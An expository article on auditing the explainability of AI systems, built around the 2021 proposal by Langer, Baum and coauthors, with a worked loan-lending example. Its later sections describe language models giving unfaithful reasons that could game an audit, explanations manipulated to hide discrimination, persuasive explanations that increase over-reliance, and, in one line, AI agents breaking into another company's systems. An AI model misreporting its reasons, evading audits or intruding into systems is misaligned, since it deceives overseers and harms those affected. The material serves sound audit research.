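# Explainability auditing for intelligent systems: the proposal of Langer, Baum and coauthors

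## What the 2021 paper proposes, and how an audit would begin

Explainability is the capacity of a computer system to provide information that helps a given group of people understand it in a given context. It matters most when nobody can tell from the outside how a system reaches its results. For example, a model that scores loan applications may combine many facts about a person in a way that neither the applicant nor the loan officer can see. An explainability audit examines whether such a system's explanations meet stated requirements. The idea had received only passing attention before Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) devoted a paper to it, *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*.

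Langer and colleagues wrote a vision paper, a genre in which researchers sketch a direction for later work. It appeared on pages 164 to 168 of the workshop proceedings of the 2021 IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference. They did not run an experiment or try out an audit procedure. Markus Langer is an organizational psychologist, and Kevin Baum and Timo Speith have degrees in both philosophy and computer science, according to the staff page of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, which helped fund the work. Stefan Hessel was at a law firm, Kathrin Hartmann at the technical university in Kaiserslautern and Jonas Wahl at the University of Bonn. All six also listed Algoright, a German registered association, as an affiliation.

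Baum works on the ethics, safety and governance of AI, and leads a group on responsible AI and machine ethics at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum*. In an interview (Baum and Steffen, 2025), he called collaboration between disciplines the key to building trustworthy AI, which is close to the thesis of the 2021 paper. But that paper's six authors did not identify who contributed which part, so there is no basis for crediting any of it to Baum alone.

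### The case for an audit

The conference matters for understanding the proposal. Requirements engineers work out and write down what a piece of software has to be like before others build it. Some requirements concern functions, such as sending a letter. Others, called non-functional requirements, concern qualities of the whole system, such as security or usability. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, class explainability as a non-functional requirement. One person can then specify it in advance and another can check it afterwards, at least in principle. Chazette and colleagues warn that such qualities are hard to elicit and validate, because people's knowledge of them is mostly tacit and because a broad aim has to become concrete functions before anyone can test it.

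The plan to certify explainability is older than the 2021 paper. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues, including Langer and Speith, named a standardized certification process as their long-term aim. An auditor investigates whether a product or process meets certain requirements, while a certificate is a public statement that it does. A certificate would therefore have little value without an audit. But an audit need not lead to a certificate, since a lender could commission one merely to find faults and publish nothing about it.

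Langer and colleagues start from AI guidelines around the world, in which explainability seems to be the most common concept. They see good reason for this, because people who understand a system can better judge whether it is robust, usable or accountable, and can improve it where it is not. But people discover a lack of explainability late. Users need some experience with a system before they realize that they cannot follow it, and regulators may find out only after a bad outcome that they cannot tell which malfunction led to it.

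An audit could reveal a missing explanation earlier, though the paper leaves this step largely implicit. If users learn that an explanation is missing only by using the system, an auditor who reads the documentation will learn no more than the regulator did. The audit therefore has to include people like the future users, doing tasks similar to their future work.

Langer and colleagues argue, as the paper's subtitle indicates, that the audit has to be multi-disciplinary, since no single discipline can define all the requirements. They grant that a separate audit from one perspective can be valuable quality control for that perspective, but it will miss problems that the others would catch. For example, an engineer can establish that a system is in principle able to give insight into its decisions without learning whether anybody gains any. They also call the technical perspective the foundation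 of the rest, because without it a system could not meet the requirements that come from psychology, law and ethics.

Neither reason fully supports the conclusion. The first shows that someone has to carry out all four kinds of check, but four separate audits could do that. The second supports an order of work, with engineers going first, and is slightly too strong. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, count human experts and printed manuals among the means of explaining a system, so a lender without any explanation software might still explain some refusals through staff who know how the scoring works. The engineers' work also depends on the work that would follow it, because an engineer cannot judge whether an explanation method is adequate until someone has settled who will read its output and for what purpose.

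A better reason for a joint audit is that all the checks must apply to the same explanation. Suppose the lender gives the engineers a complete and accurate record of how the model arrived at a score, and gives the psychologists a friendly three-line letter that applicants find easy to follow. Both audits would succeed, but no applicant would have received an explanation that is both accurate and understandable. Separate teams writing separate reports could easily miss this.

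### Fourteen headings

Langer and colleagues call the things to check "dimensions" and offer them as examples. They say that other perspectives, such as a sociological one, could be added to the four.

| Perspective | Heading | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Functional explainability | Can people gain insight through the system's design (ante-hoc) or an added method (post-hoc), for single outputs (local) or for the system as a whole (global)? |
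| Technical | Faithful explainability | Does the information describe the system's decision-making accurately? |
| Technical | Interactive explainability | Can explanations adapt to people's needs and background knowledge? |
| Technical | Explainability trade-off | Did someone choose between explainability and accuracy or efficiency, and justify the choice? |
| Psychological | Understandability | Does the information help people understand how the system decides? |
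| Psychological | Context-dependency | Does it suit the reader's goals and situation, for instance a doctor short of time? |
| Psychological | Usability | Can people find and use the information easily? |
| Psychological | Honesty | Does the explanation inform people, or does it nudge and persuade them? |
| Legal | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Does the operator process personal data lawfully and follow the rules on automated decisions? |
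| Legal | Cybersecurity Act | What does EU law ask for in the way of security? |
| Legal | Proposal for an AI Act | Does the use fall under a ban, or under the stricter rules for high-risk systems? |
| Ethical | Responsibility | Can a person decide responsibly on this information, and can others tell who answers for the decision? |
| Ethical | Non-discrimination | Can people detect whether attributes such as race or gender affected the result, even indirectly? |
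| Ethical | Moral right to explanation | Can people contest decisions about them? |

Unlike the other headings, the legal ones name statutes, and much of what the authors list under them concerns whether a system is lawful, such as whether it has a legal basis for processing data or adequate security. A system can lack both and still be easy to explain. The authors note that the Cybersecurity Act places no binding requirements on intelligent systems and only sets up a voluntary certification scheme. The AI Act, which was a proposal from April 2021, has since become EU law.

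The larger problem for anyone auditing a real system is that the list has no thresholds, weights or rules for resolving conflicts. It doesn't specify, for example, how many applicants out of ten must understand a refusal letter for it to count as understandable, or whether a good result on usability makes up for a poor one on faithfulness. Langer and colleagues mention one conflict themselves, which is that the organization deploying a system may want explanations that steer its users, and the users may object. A lender would soon meet another, since a letter short enough for every applicant will omit most of what the model took into account. The trade-off heading requires a justified decision, but only about the choice between explainability and accuracy or efficiency. Langer and colleagues describe their list as rough, a possible starting point for a checklist, and leave concrete procedures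 to future work.

### Writing a requirement that an auditor can check

The auditor needs a testable statement before any threshold can help, and "the loan model must be explainable" is too vague to test. The definition by Köhl and colleagues, which *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) presents alongside several later ones, has variables that the auditor must fill in with the missing details. Under this definition, an explanation, once someone has processed it in a context C, makes any representative of a group G understand some matter X with respect to an aspect Y.

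The wording builds on an earlier definition by Bohlender and Köhl, who explain most of the slots with a car navigation system. The system sends a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a report of an accident. An engineer could find this reason in the log of incoming traffic messages, but the average driver could not. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would be enough for the driver. So whether something is an explanation depends on the group. "Representative" means a person with the knowledge and abilities typical of that group, so an otherwise good explanation does not fail because a single driver has never learned to read a map. Bohlender and Köhl left context as a possible extension, for cases where time is short, and the later definition gives it a slot of its own.

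Now take the lender whose model recommends refusing a loan. For the applicant, a requirement could read:

> Any representative applicant for consumer credit who reads the refusal letter at home, without help, understands from it which entries in the application counted most towards the refusal.

And for the loan officer who has to approve or overrule the recommendation:

> Any representative loan officer who reads the on-screen explanation in the five minutes available for each file will understand from it whether the recommendation rests on wrong, missing or outdated data.

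Both sentences concern the same model and the same refusal, but the lender may meet the first and fail the second. An applicant can learn what counted from a letter that names existing debt as the main reason, but the officer can't learn from it that the debt figure is a year old and that the applicant has since paid off the debt. Whether the model is explainable therefore depends on the group, context and aspect in question.

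An auditor can take the groups and aspects from a longer 2021 paper by Langer, Oster and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the audit proposal. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* distinguishes five classes of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Loan officers, for example, are users, and loan applicants are affected parties. Each class has "desiderata", meaning its interests, expectations, needs and demands, and the team collected 29 of them from more than 100 publications. In their model, a method of explanation provides information that helps someone understand the system, and this understanding affects how far that person's desiderata are satisfied. The context influences how well the information leads to understanding and how well the understanding leads to satisfaction.

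An auditor would start at the end of the chain, with what each group wants. Officers want to trust the system to the right degree, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so their requirement is about faulty data. Applicants want fairness above all, which the requirement for the refusal letter does not yet cover. The lender therefore needs another requirement with the same group and context but a different aspect, namely whether gender or ethnicity influenced the result.

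The list of desiderata is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because most of the publications behind it only assert that explanations serve a given desideratum, and relatively few tested this. Where a publication did not name the stakeholders concerned, Langer and colleagues assigned them by common sense, so an auditor would benefit from asking some actual applicants what they want. Not every desideratum should become a requirement. The team gives the example of a personnel selection test, where explaining a low score might teach candidates to game the test. A lender could raise the same objection to explaining its credit score.

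They also separate two ways of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. The system can be fair, or a person can be able to tell whether it is fair, which is what explanations directly help with. If the lender's model disadvantages women, a good explanation will let a regulator see this, but the bias will remain until somebody changes the model. A lender could therefore pass an explainability audit with an unfair model.

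Once the requirement is written, the auditor needs a test for "understand". Bohlender and Köhl insist on genuine understanding rather than the feeling of it, so asking applicants whether they found the letter clear is not enough. Langer and colleagues list tasks that earlier studies used, such as having people predict what a model would decide for a person with a given profile. For the refusal letter, the auditor could show applicants several altered versions of an application and ask which of them the model would accept. Success in a task does not prove understanding either. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer who is given the fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a credit card on the lender's advice could get the next loan without ever knowing why the first application failed.

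The phrase "any representative" also needs care. Under a strict reading, a single typical applicant who misunderstands the letter is enough to fail it, while a loose reading lets an auditor who wants the lender to pass dismiss everyone who misunderstands as untypical. Fixing the group's membership criteria and the pass mark before the test begins avoids both problems. Neither the definition nor the 2021 proposal supplies a pass mark, so whoever commissions the audit has to choose and defend one.

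### What requirements researchers made of it

Later work in requirements engineering has mostly focused on this first step, writing requirements. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues built a template in 2025 that follows the sentence pattern of Köhl and colleagues. They applied it to a system that infers the current phase of a surgical operation from sensor data, and report that the template made the project's existing requirements more complete.

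In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (June 2026), Obaidi, Droste and colleagues present a guideline with ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, which they chose with the help of a survey of 20 practitioners. One property is verifiability, which means there must be objective criteria or tests for whether a system satisfies the requirement. Another is singularity, which means each requirement contains only one condition. This is a good reason to keep the applicant's question about fairness separate from the question about the main grounds for refusal. Correctness ranked high in the survey, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can tell from the text of a requirement alone whether it captures what the stakeholder needs.

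They also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline. Six practitioners took 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it. Since everyone worked by hand first, practice may account for part of the gain. Eighteen developers then rated the quality of the results, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. One of the weakest drafts required in-app explanations to make a mathematics app easier to understand, but it did not specify which parts of the app were hard or how to verify success, so an auditor could not use it.

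Leue and colleagues revised the definition of explainability in August 2026, partly for use in certification and auditing. They credit the 2021 audit paper with a call for a parametrized definition or a meta-model of explainability, but it contains neither. Under their definition, an explanation has to contribute measurably to understanding, in service of a stated goal, but no longer has to make a person understand something. This is more realistic about how people learn, since one message rarely settles a question. It is also more lenient for an audit, because a letter that helped applicants only slightly would pass unless someone set a minimum for how much it must help.

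They are also stricter than Köhl and colleagues in requiring the information to be provably correct, by which they mean that it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context. They support this change with two invented traffic scenarios, without test subjects. The condition suits systems that engineers design from formal models. A credit model that has learned its behaviour from past loans has no such proof, and it is difficult even to test whether an explanation of such a model is faithful.

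## Checking whether explanations match what the system does

The auditor's first technical question is what kind of explanation the system offers, because that determines how much there is to test. If the lender scores applications with a short list of rules, the system is explainable by design, and a refusal letter can repeat the rule that led to the refusal. If the lender uses hundreds of decision trees, it needs an added method to explain the scores. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one output at a time. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP adds the inputs one after another, records how much each changes the score, and averages over all possible orders.

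*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations alone to predict the decisions of rule-based models on three sets of credit data. Explanations taken from the rules never produced a false positive, as expected, because they are parts of the model. Explanations from LIME, a method added to the model, had false positive rates of 3.33%, 15.71% and 19.78%. An auditor therefore has to test explanations that come from an added method.

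### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers have many ways to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) begins with three. Let s(x) be the model's score for its decision on an input x, such as the decision to refuse an application.

- Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number. The auditor changes the input by an amount I, uses the numbers φ to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error: (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.
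- Sufficiency applies to explanations that single out a set R of inputs. The auditor keeps R and removes everything else: s(x) − s(x with only R). Lower is better, because a small loss means that R was enough to support the decision.
- Comprehensiveness applies to the same kind of explanation, but the auditor removes R and keeps the rest: s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because a large loss means that the decision depended on R.

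Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs, for which they compare three explanations of one output, a score of 20. One explanation has an infidelity of zero because it predicts exactly what happens when any single input changes, yet it comes last on both other measures. Of the remaining two, one does better on sufficiency (13 against 14) and the other on comprehensiveness (19 against 15). The proof does not show how often such reversals occur with real models.

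A refusal letter alone can produce one. In another example from the same paper, the model estimates the log-odds of default, so a higher score counts against the applicant. Compared with an approved reference profile, a record of late payments (delinquency) adds 3, and many recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization (using most of the available credit) add 4, but only when they occur together.

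Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in such letters with baseline Shapley, a method related to SHAP. It starts from the reference profile, switches the factors one by one to the applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. Whichever of credit history and utilization is switched later gets all 4 points, so each averages 2. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries 2.5, so a letter with two reasons will list those. But correcting utilization alone would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting either listed factor. Because the letter leaves out utilization, an applicant would have no reason from it to check whether that figure is wrong.

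The same numbers can be used for a further calculation, which Shanklin and colleagues do not make. This calculation uses log-odds, although sufficiency and comprehensiveness were originally defined on probabilities. "Removing" a factor here means resetting it to the reference value.

| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness: fall in score after resetting the listed factors (higher is better) | Sufficiency: fall in score after resetting all the others (lower is better) |
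|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Utilization and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 4 | 5.5 |

The letter that names delinquency and inquiries is best for sufficiency, and the one that names utilization and delinquency is best for comprehensiveness. Using infidelity leads to a third letter if the auditor resets one factor at a time. The numbers that perfectly predict the resulting changes are 4 for credit history, 4 for utilization, and 3 and 2.5 for the other two factors, so this letter names credit history and utilization. It is the worst of the three for comprehensiveness, because correcting both factors achieves no more than correcting one.

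Shanklin and colleagues think nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate before settling what is being claimed, which depends on how the explanation is used. They therefore don't treat any one of the measures as the true one. They apply this view to the adverse action notice, the letter a US creditor must send after refusing credit. Under rules dating back to 1976, the notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official commentary, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still stands.

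The rules help to choose the reference profile. A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, and one method in the commentary compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every factor. With that profile as the reference, a notice could list a weakness that many approved applicants share.

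Deciding how to treat joint effects is harder. The notices are partly meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications, which is a reason to list utilization. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the reverse case. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

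The requirement that applicants understand which entries "counted most" fits all three letters in the table, so the auditor has to get the lender to define it more exactly. The loan officer's requirement is about wrong or outdated data, which favours factors whose correction would change the score a lot. The lender and auditor should also agree on the measure and the reference profile before computing any results. Otherwise the lender can probably find a combination of the two that supports the letter it already sends.

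### What the auditor needs to see

All three measures require someone to run the model on altered applications. A consumer group that collects refusal letters can't do that. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much such outsiders could verify from a sample of decisions and their explanations.

In their set-up, a local explanation consists of a region around a case and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, a lender might write to an applicant that it refuses people with an income below €25,000 and two missed payments. The auditor looks for other applicants in that region and calculates the local loss, which is the share for whom the model's decision differs from the rule's. The auditor also sets a threshold γ, and the explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss is γ or more.

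The amount of data needed depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region, because the sample has to include enough people from each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this amount grows roughly as 1/λ. With less data, every auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. They also describe a method that succeeds with roughly this much data.

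To show how small regions can get, they construct data on three nested spheres in d dimensions. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that uses a ball-shaped region and a linear rule either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 20, that is about one point in 1.16 billion, and no lender has that many applicants. For d = 5, the bound is one in 81.

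So outsiders who see only decisions and explanations often cannot verify the explanations, and how hard this is depends on the number of inputs. The spheres are artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that rules like the one in the letter can be auditable for tables with few columns. A consumer group could start by counting how many of its cases fall into each region. The theorems don't cover Shapley methods such as SHAP, which supply neither a region nor a rule, or auditors who have access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see such access as the only way forward. An auditor who can query the model freely could create test cases inside a tiny region, although some of them might be unrealistic.

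In later work, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for rules that predict the same label throughout a region, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) partly fill the gap for SHAP. Their paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be doing on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP fails this test when an outsider knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can divide the inputs into arbitrarily small pieces, so it can produce the given SHAP values for one applicant and treat almost everyone else in any way. Once the outsider knows a maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing how deep its trees are, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the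 explanations would narrow the possibilities by much.

Outsiders could also build an imitation of the model and explain the imitation instead. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), researchers tried this with Amazon's product recommendations, following an investigation by the news organization The Markup. SHAP gave contradictory explanations for different imitations, so the results depended on how the researchers built the imitation.

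Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, propose a method for lenders who want to keep their model confidential. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, then attaches to each explanation a proof that a version of LIME produced it from that model. For neural networks and standard LIME, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. This would stop a lender from inventing explanations or swapping models. It wouldn't make LIME more faithful, so an applicant could still receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof.

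In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that cherry-picked explanations are hard to detect even with full access to the procedure that generates them. They study explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. It would have approved her if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man, or if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been one year older. The explanation that mentions gender requires fewer changes (two against three), but the other is slightly closer to her actual profile by a common measure of distance (1.025 against 1.044). A lender who looks at both before declaring a selection rule can choose a rule that hides the role of gender and still appear to have followed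 it. Hinns and colleagues recommend standardized, reproducible procedures instead of detection afterwards.

The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor suspects. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. In one task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, was decisive for catching this. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than access. These were simulations with small classifiers, and the simulated auditors had learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may lack.

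Real auditors may also get far less access. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

### A misleading trust score

With so many measures available, it is tempting to combine them. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, did this for models that classify malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. Their Trust Score is the average of two numbers. Robustness is high if an explanation hardly changes when the auditor adds a little noise to the input. Fidelity is meant to capture whether the features at the top of an explanation matter to the model. The auditor replaces the top k features with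 their average values and, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, calculates:

> fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a fidelity near 1 means that replacing the features noticeably shifts the prediction, but under their formula it means the prediction barely changes. If the prediction doesn't change, the fraction is 0 and fidelity is 1. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.2, fidelity is 0.25. The published results agree with the formula, since fidelity mostly falls as more features are replaced.

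How fidelity is calculated affects which explanations look trustworthy. For the neural network, replacing the three features that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction by an average of 1.6%, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. SHAP had found features that mattered more to the prediction, but LIME got the better Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Subtracting fidelity from 1, to match the text's definition, reverses the order, with about 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for LIME.

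The robustness score has a different flaw, which is that it can reward empty explanations. For some inputs to a model made of many decision trees, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each value to make the calculation possible, which turns an empty explanation into one that rates all features equally. An explanation that stays empty under noise then counts as perfectly stable, and this combination of model and explainer got the highest robustness in the study, 0.978. They noticed the empty explanations and advise caution, but readers couldn't detect them from the score alone. Scoring a random ranking and an empty explanation alongside the real ones would have exposed both problems.

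A correct formula can also fail to detect deliberate deception. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), researchers altered discriminatory models so that SHAP and LIME would show the discriminatory feature as unimportant. One standard measure records how much disturbing the top-ranked features changes the prediction. It didn't always score the manipulated explanations worse than the correct ones.

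### Explanations in words

A language model that assesses an application can also write out its reasons, but even fluent reasons may not be the ones that determined the result. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared the importance that five language models reported for each factor with the measured effect of changing that factor. When the explanations were unfaithful, the models often understated factors that had mattered or overstated others. Written reasoning therefore needs the same testing as any other explanation. If an auditor mainly checks the factors that a model reports as important, the model can do better by leaving some out. Using a small share of the tests on factors chosen regardless of the report removes this advantage without increasing the number of tests. In a loan audit, for example, some tests should check the effect of gender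 even if no explanation mentions it.

Language models also make it easier to adapt explanations to the reader, which the 2021 proposal lists as interactive explainability. If applicants can ask follow-up questions, every answer is a new explanation, and checking a few standard letters is no longer enough. Automatic checks can help. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires that the contributions cited in a text, together with a baseline and a remainder, add up to the stated estimate, and that every number in the text comes from the underlying breakdown. A text can pass these checks even if the breakdown is wrong, so the paper separately tests whether the cited factors are the influential ones.

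### Justifying a model that is hard to explain

The remaining technical question is whether the developer had a good reason to choose a model that needs all this testing. A general belief that complex models are more accurate isn't enough, although Langer and colleagues hold that some systems cannot become explainable without losing accuracy or efficiency. The Madagascar study, whose team also trained a more restricted version of each model, shows why. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model with trees up to six levels deep scored 0.992, and a version limited to three levels scored 0.997. The neural network's score fell from 0.999 to 0.888 when it was restricted. With only 45 test records, the small difference between the tree models means little, but the results give no reason to prefer the deeper trees.

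An auditor should therefore ask the lender how well the best simple model it tried performed on the same data, with a margin of error. A lender that never tried one cannot know how much performance it would lose by using an explainable model. If the complex model performs better, the lender should express the gain in terms of loans, such as defaults avoided per thousand applications, and compare it with the number of refused applicants whose letters fail the agreed faithfulness test. Avoiding two defaults per thousand applications would be a weak defence of the complex model if one letter in ten gave the wrong reasons.

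## Checking whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to the loan officer who reads it. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) warns that evaluations without human participants may fail to show this. The psychological and ethical headings of the 2021 proposal depend on what an explanation enables a person to do, so an auditor can check many of them with the same people and files.

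### A test with loan officers

To test whether the on-screen explanation helps officers notice that a recommendation rests on wrong or outdated data, the auditor needs some recommendations that are known to be wrong. The auditor can create them by changing an entry in some files so that the model's recommendation flips, and leaving evidence of the mistake elsewhere in the same file, such as a bank letter confirming that the applicant has paid off a debt. This is easier than looking for wrong recommendations in repayment records, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Planted errors cover only bad data, so the auditor needs separate test cases for a model that draws bad conclusions from good data.

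The auditor then divides the officers at random into two groups. Both groups see the system's recommendation and have the usual five minutes per file, but only one sees the explanation. The auditor could instead use the staged design in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reveals the prediction and the explanation one after the other to measure the effect of each. This design needs fewer officers, but asking them to reconsider each file probably makes them more careful than they would be at work.

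The participants should be working loan officers. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time, clicked less and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Experience improved results with the less accurate system but worsened them with the more accurate one, so a test with students could mislead the auditor in either direction.

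Here is an invented example of the scoring. Out of 100 files, the system is right about 80 and wrong about 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the system when it is right (80 files) | 70 | 76 |
| Officers follow the system when it is wrong (20 files) | 12 | 17 |
| Correct decisions (100 files) | 70 + 8 = 78 | 76 + 3 = 79 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 85% |

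The officers now catch only 3 of the 20 errors, down from 8, and catching errors is the reason for having them there. Someone who looked only at total accuracy would miss this, because it improves slightly. The results of a satisfaction survey might look better still, because the officers now agree with the system in 93 files instead of 82 and may well feel surer of their decisions. If they had approved every recommendation, they would have made 80 correct decisions.

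The small gain in accuracy also depends on how many cases with wrong recommendations the auditor included. If officers follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as in the table, explanations increase correct decisions only when the system is right more than about 77% of the time. If the system were right 60% of the time, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 68.5 to 63 per hundred.

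Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker approached human oversight through signal detection in a 2024 paper, which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists among Baum's publications. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how inclined they are to give one of the answers. The standard measure of the first is

> d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

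where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that officers override right and wrong recommendations equally often. In the invented example it falls from 0.90 to 0.61, so the explanations made officers more inclined to follow the system and worse at judging when they should.

With only one officer per group, a difference of five files could be luck, so the auditor needs many officers in each. A sensible pass mark would at least require that explanations not increase over-reliance.

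### Trust, acceptance and better decisions

Langer and colleagues expect three benefits from explanations that meet the psychological requirements. People would develop warranted trust, meaning they know when to follow the system. They would accept the system and use it. They would also make better decisions together with the system.

The evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions is mostly disappointing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers gave people predictions with or without explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. They made people follow the predictions more often, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the prediction could tell right predictions from wrong ones fairly well. The researchers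 note that their result agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis, which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than the prediction alone.

Buijsman doesn't think such results count against explanations in general. In several of the disappointing studies, participants who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. They had not come to understand the system, so the studies can't show what understanding would achieve. In two other studies Buijsman cites, explanations that made it easier to check the system's answer for the task at hand reduced over-reliance. In a third, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. When the chatbot got worse, people who received only answers kept relying on it as before, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

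This defence is reasonable as a claim about what explanations could do, but any failure could too easily be dismissed by saying that the explanation wasn't a real one. Although the defence doesn't help a lender whose own explanation fails the test, it suggests including a few prediction tasks in the same session, because the remedy depends on the result. If officers can't predict the model's recommendations, the explanation needs work. If they can but still follow wrong ones, the cause is probably something else, such as time pressure.

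Schmidt and Steffen (2025) consider trust reasonable only if the system is trustworthy and the user is in a position to know this, so a high level of trust is not enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a favourable result that falls short of this standard. In its experiment, explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

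There is better evidence that explanations increase acceptance, at least among users, who often follow a system more when they receive explanations. This can help when people rely too little on an accurate system. In an experiment with hotel reviews that Buijsman describes, participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with a system that was 86% accurate. Applicants may react differently. In a 2022 paper on responsibility, Baum and three other philosophers cite earlier work by Langer in which more information about a digital application process could make an employer less attractive. Acceptance is also of little use if people can't notice the system's errors, as the 93 files in the invented example show.

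If a lender gets a poor result and trains its officers instead of changing the explanation, the auditor should repeat the test after the training, because training can make performance worse. Buijsman reports on a study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for business problems that it handled badly. Those who used it without training did 16% worse than consultants who worked unaided, and those who used it after a short training did 29% worse.

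### Explanations that persuade

The honesty heading matters because the lender and its officers can want different things from an explanation. The lender may want officers to get through many files and rarely override the system, while an officer who has to sign the decision wants to find any file the system gets wrong. An explanation that makes every recommendation sound convincing helps the lender but makes the system's errors harder for the officer to find, even if each sentence in it is true.

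Language models can easily produce long, plausible explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier studies which found that people tend to believe such explanations without examining whether they are accurate or coherent. Combining pictures and text can make this worse. According to the literature review in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people can be doubly misled when the picture and the text are both wrong, but they are more likely to question the system when the two conflict.

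An auditor can test for persuasion by adding a third group of officers, who receive fluent text that argues for the recommendation but cites nothing specific from the file. If this text increases agreement as much as the real explanation does, officers are probably responding to the fluency. The auditor should also ask how the lender chose the wording. A lender that tried several versions and kept the one with the fewest overrides has selected for persuasion, even if nobody meant to. A simple safeguard is to require every explanation to include the strongest entry against the recommendation.

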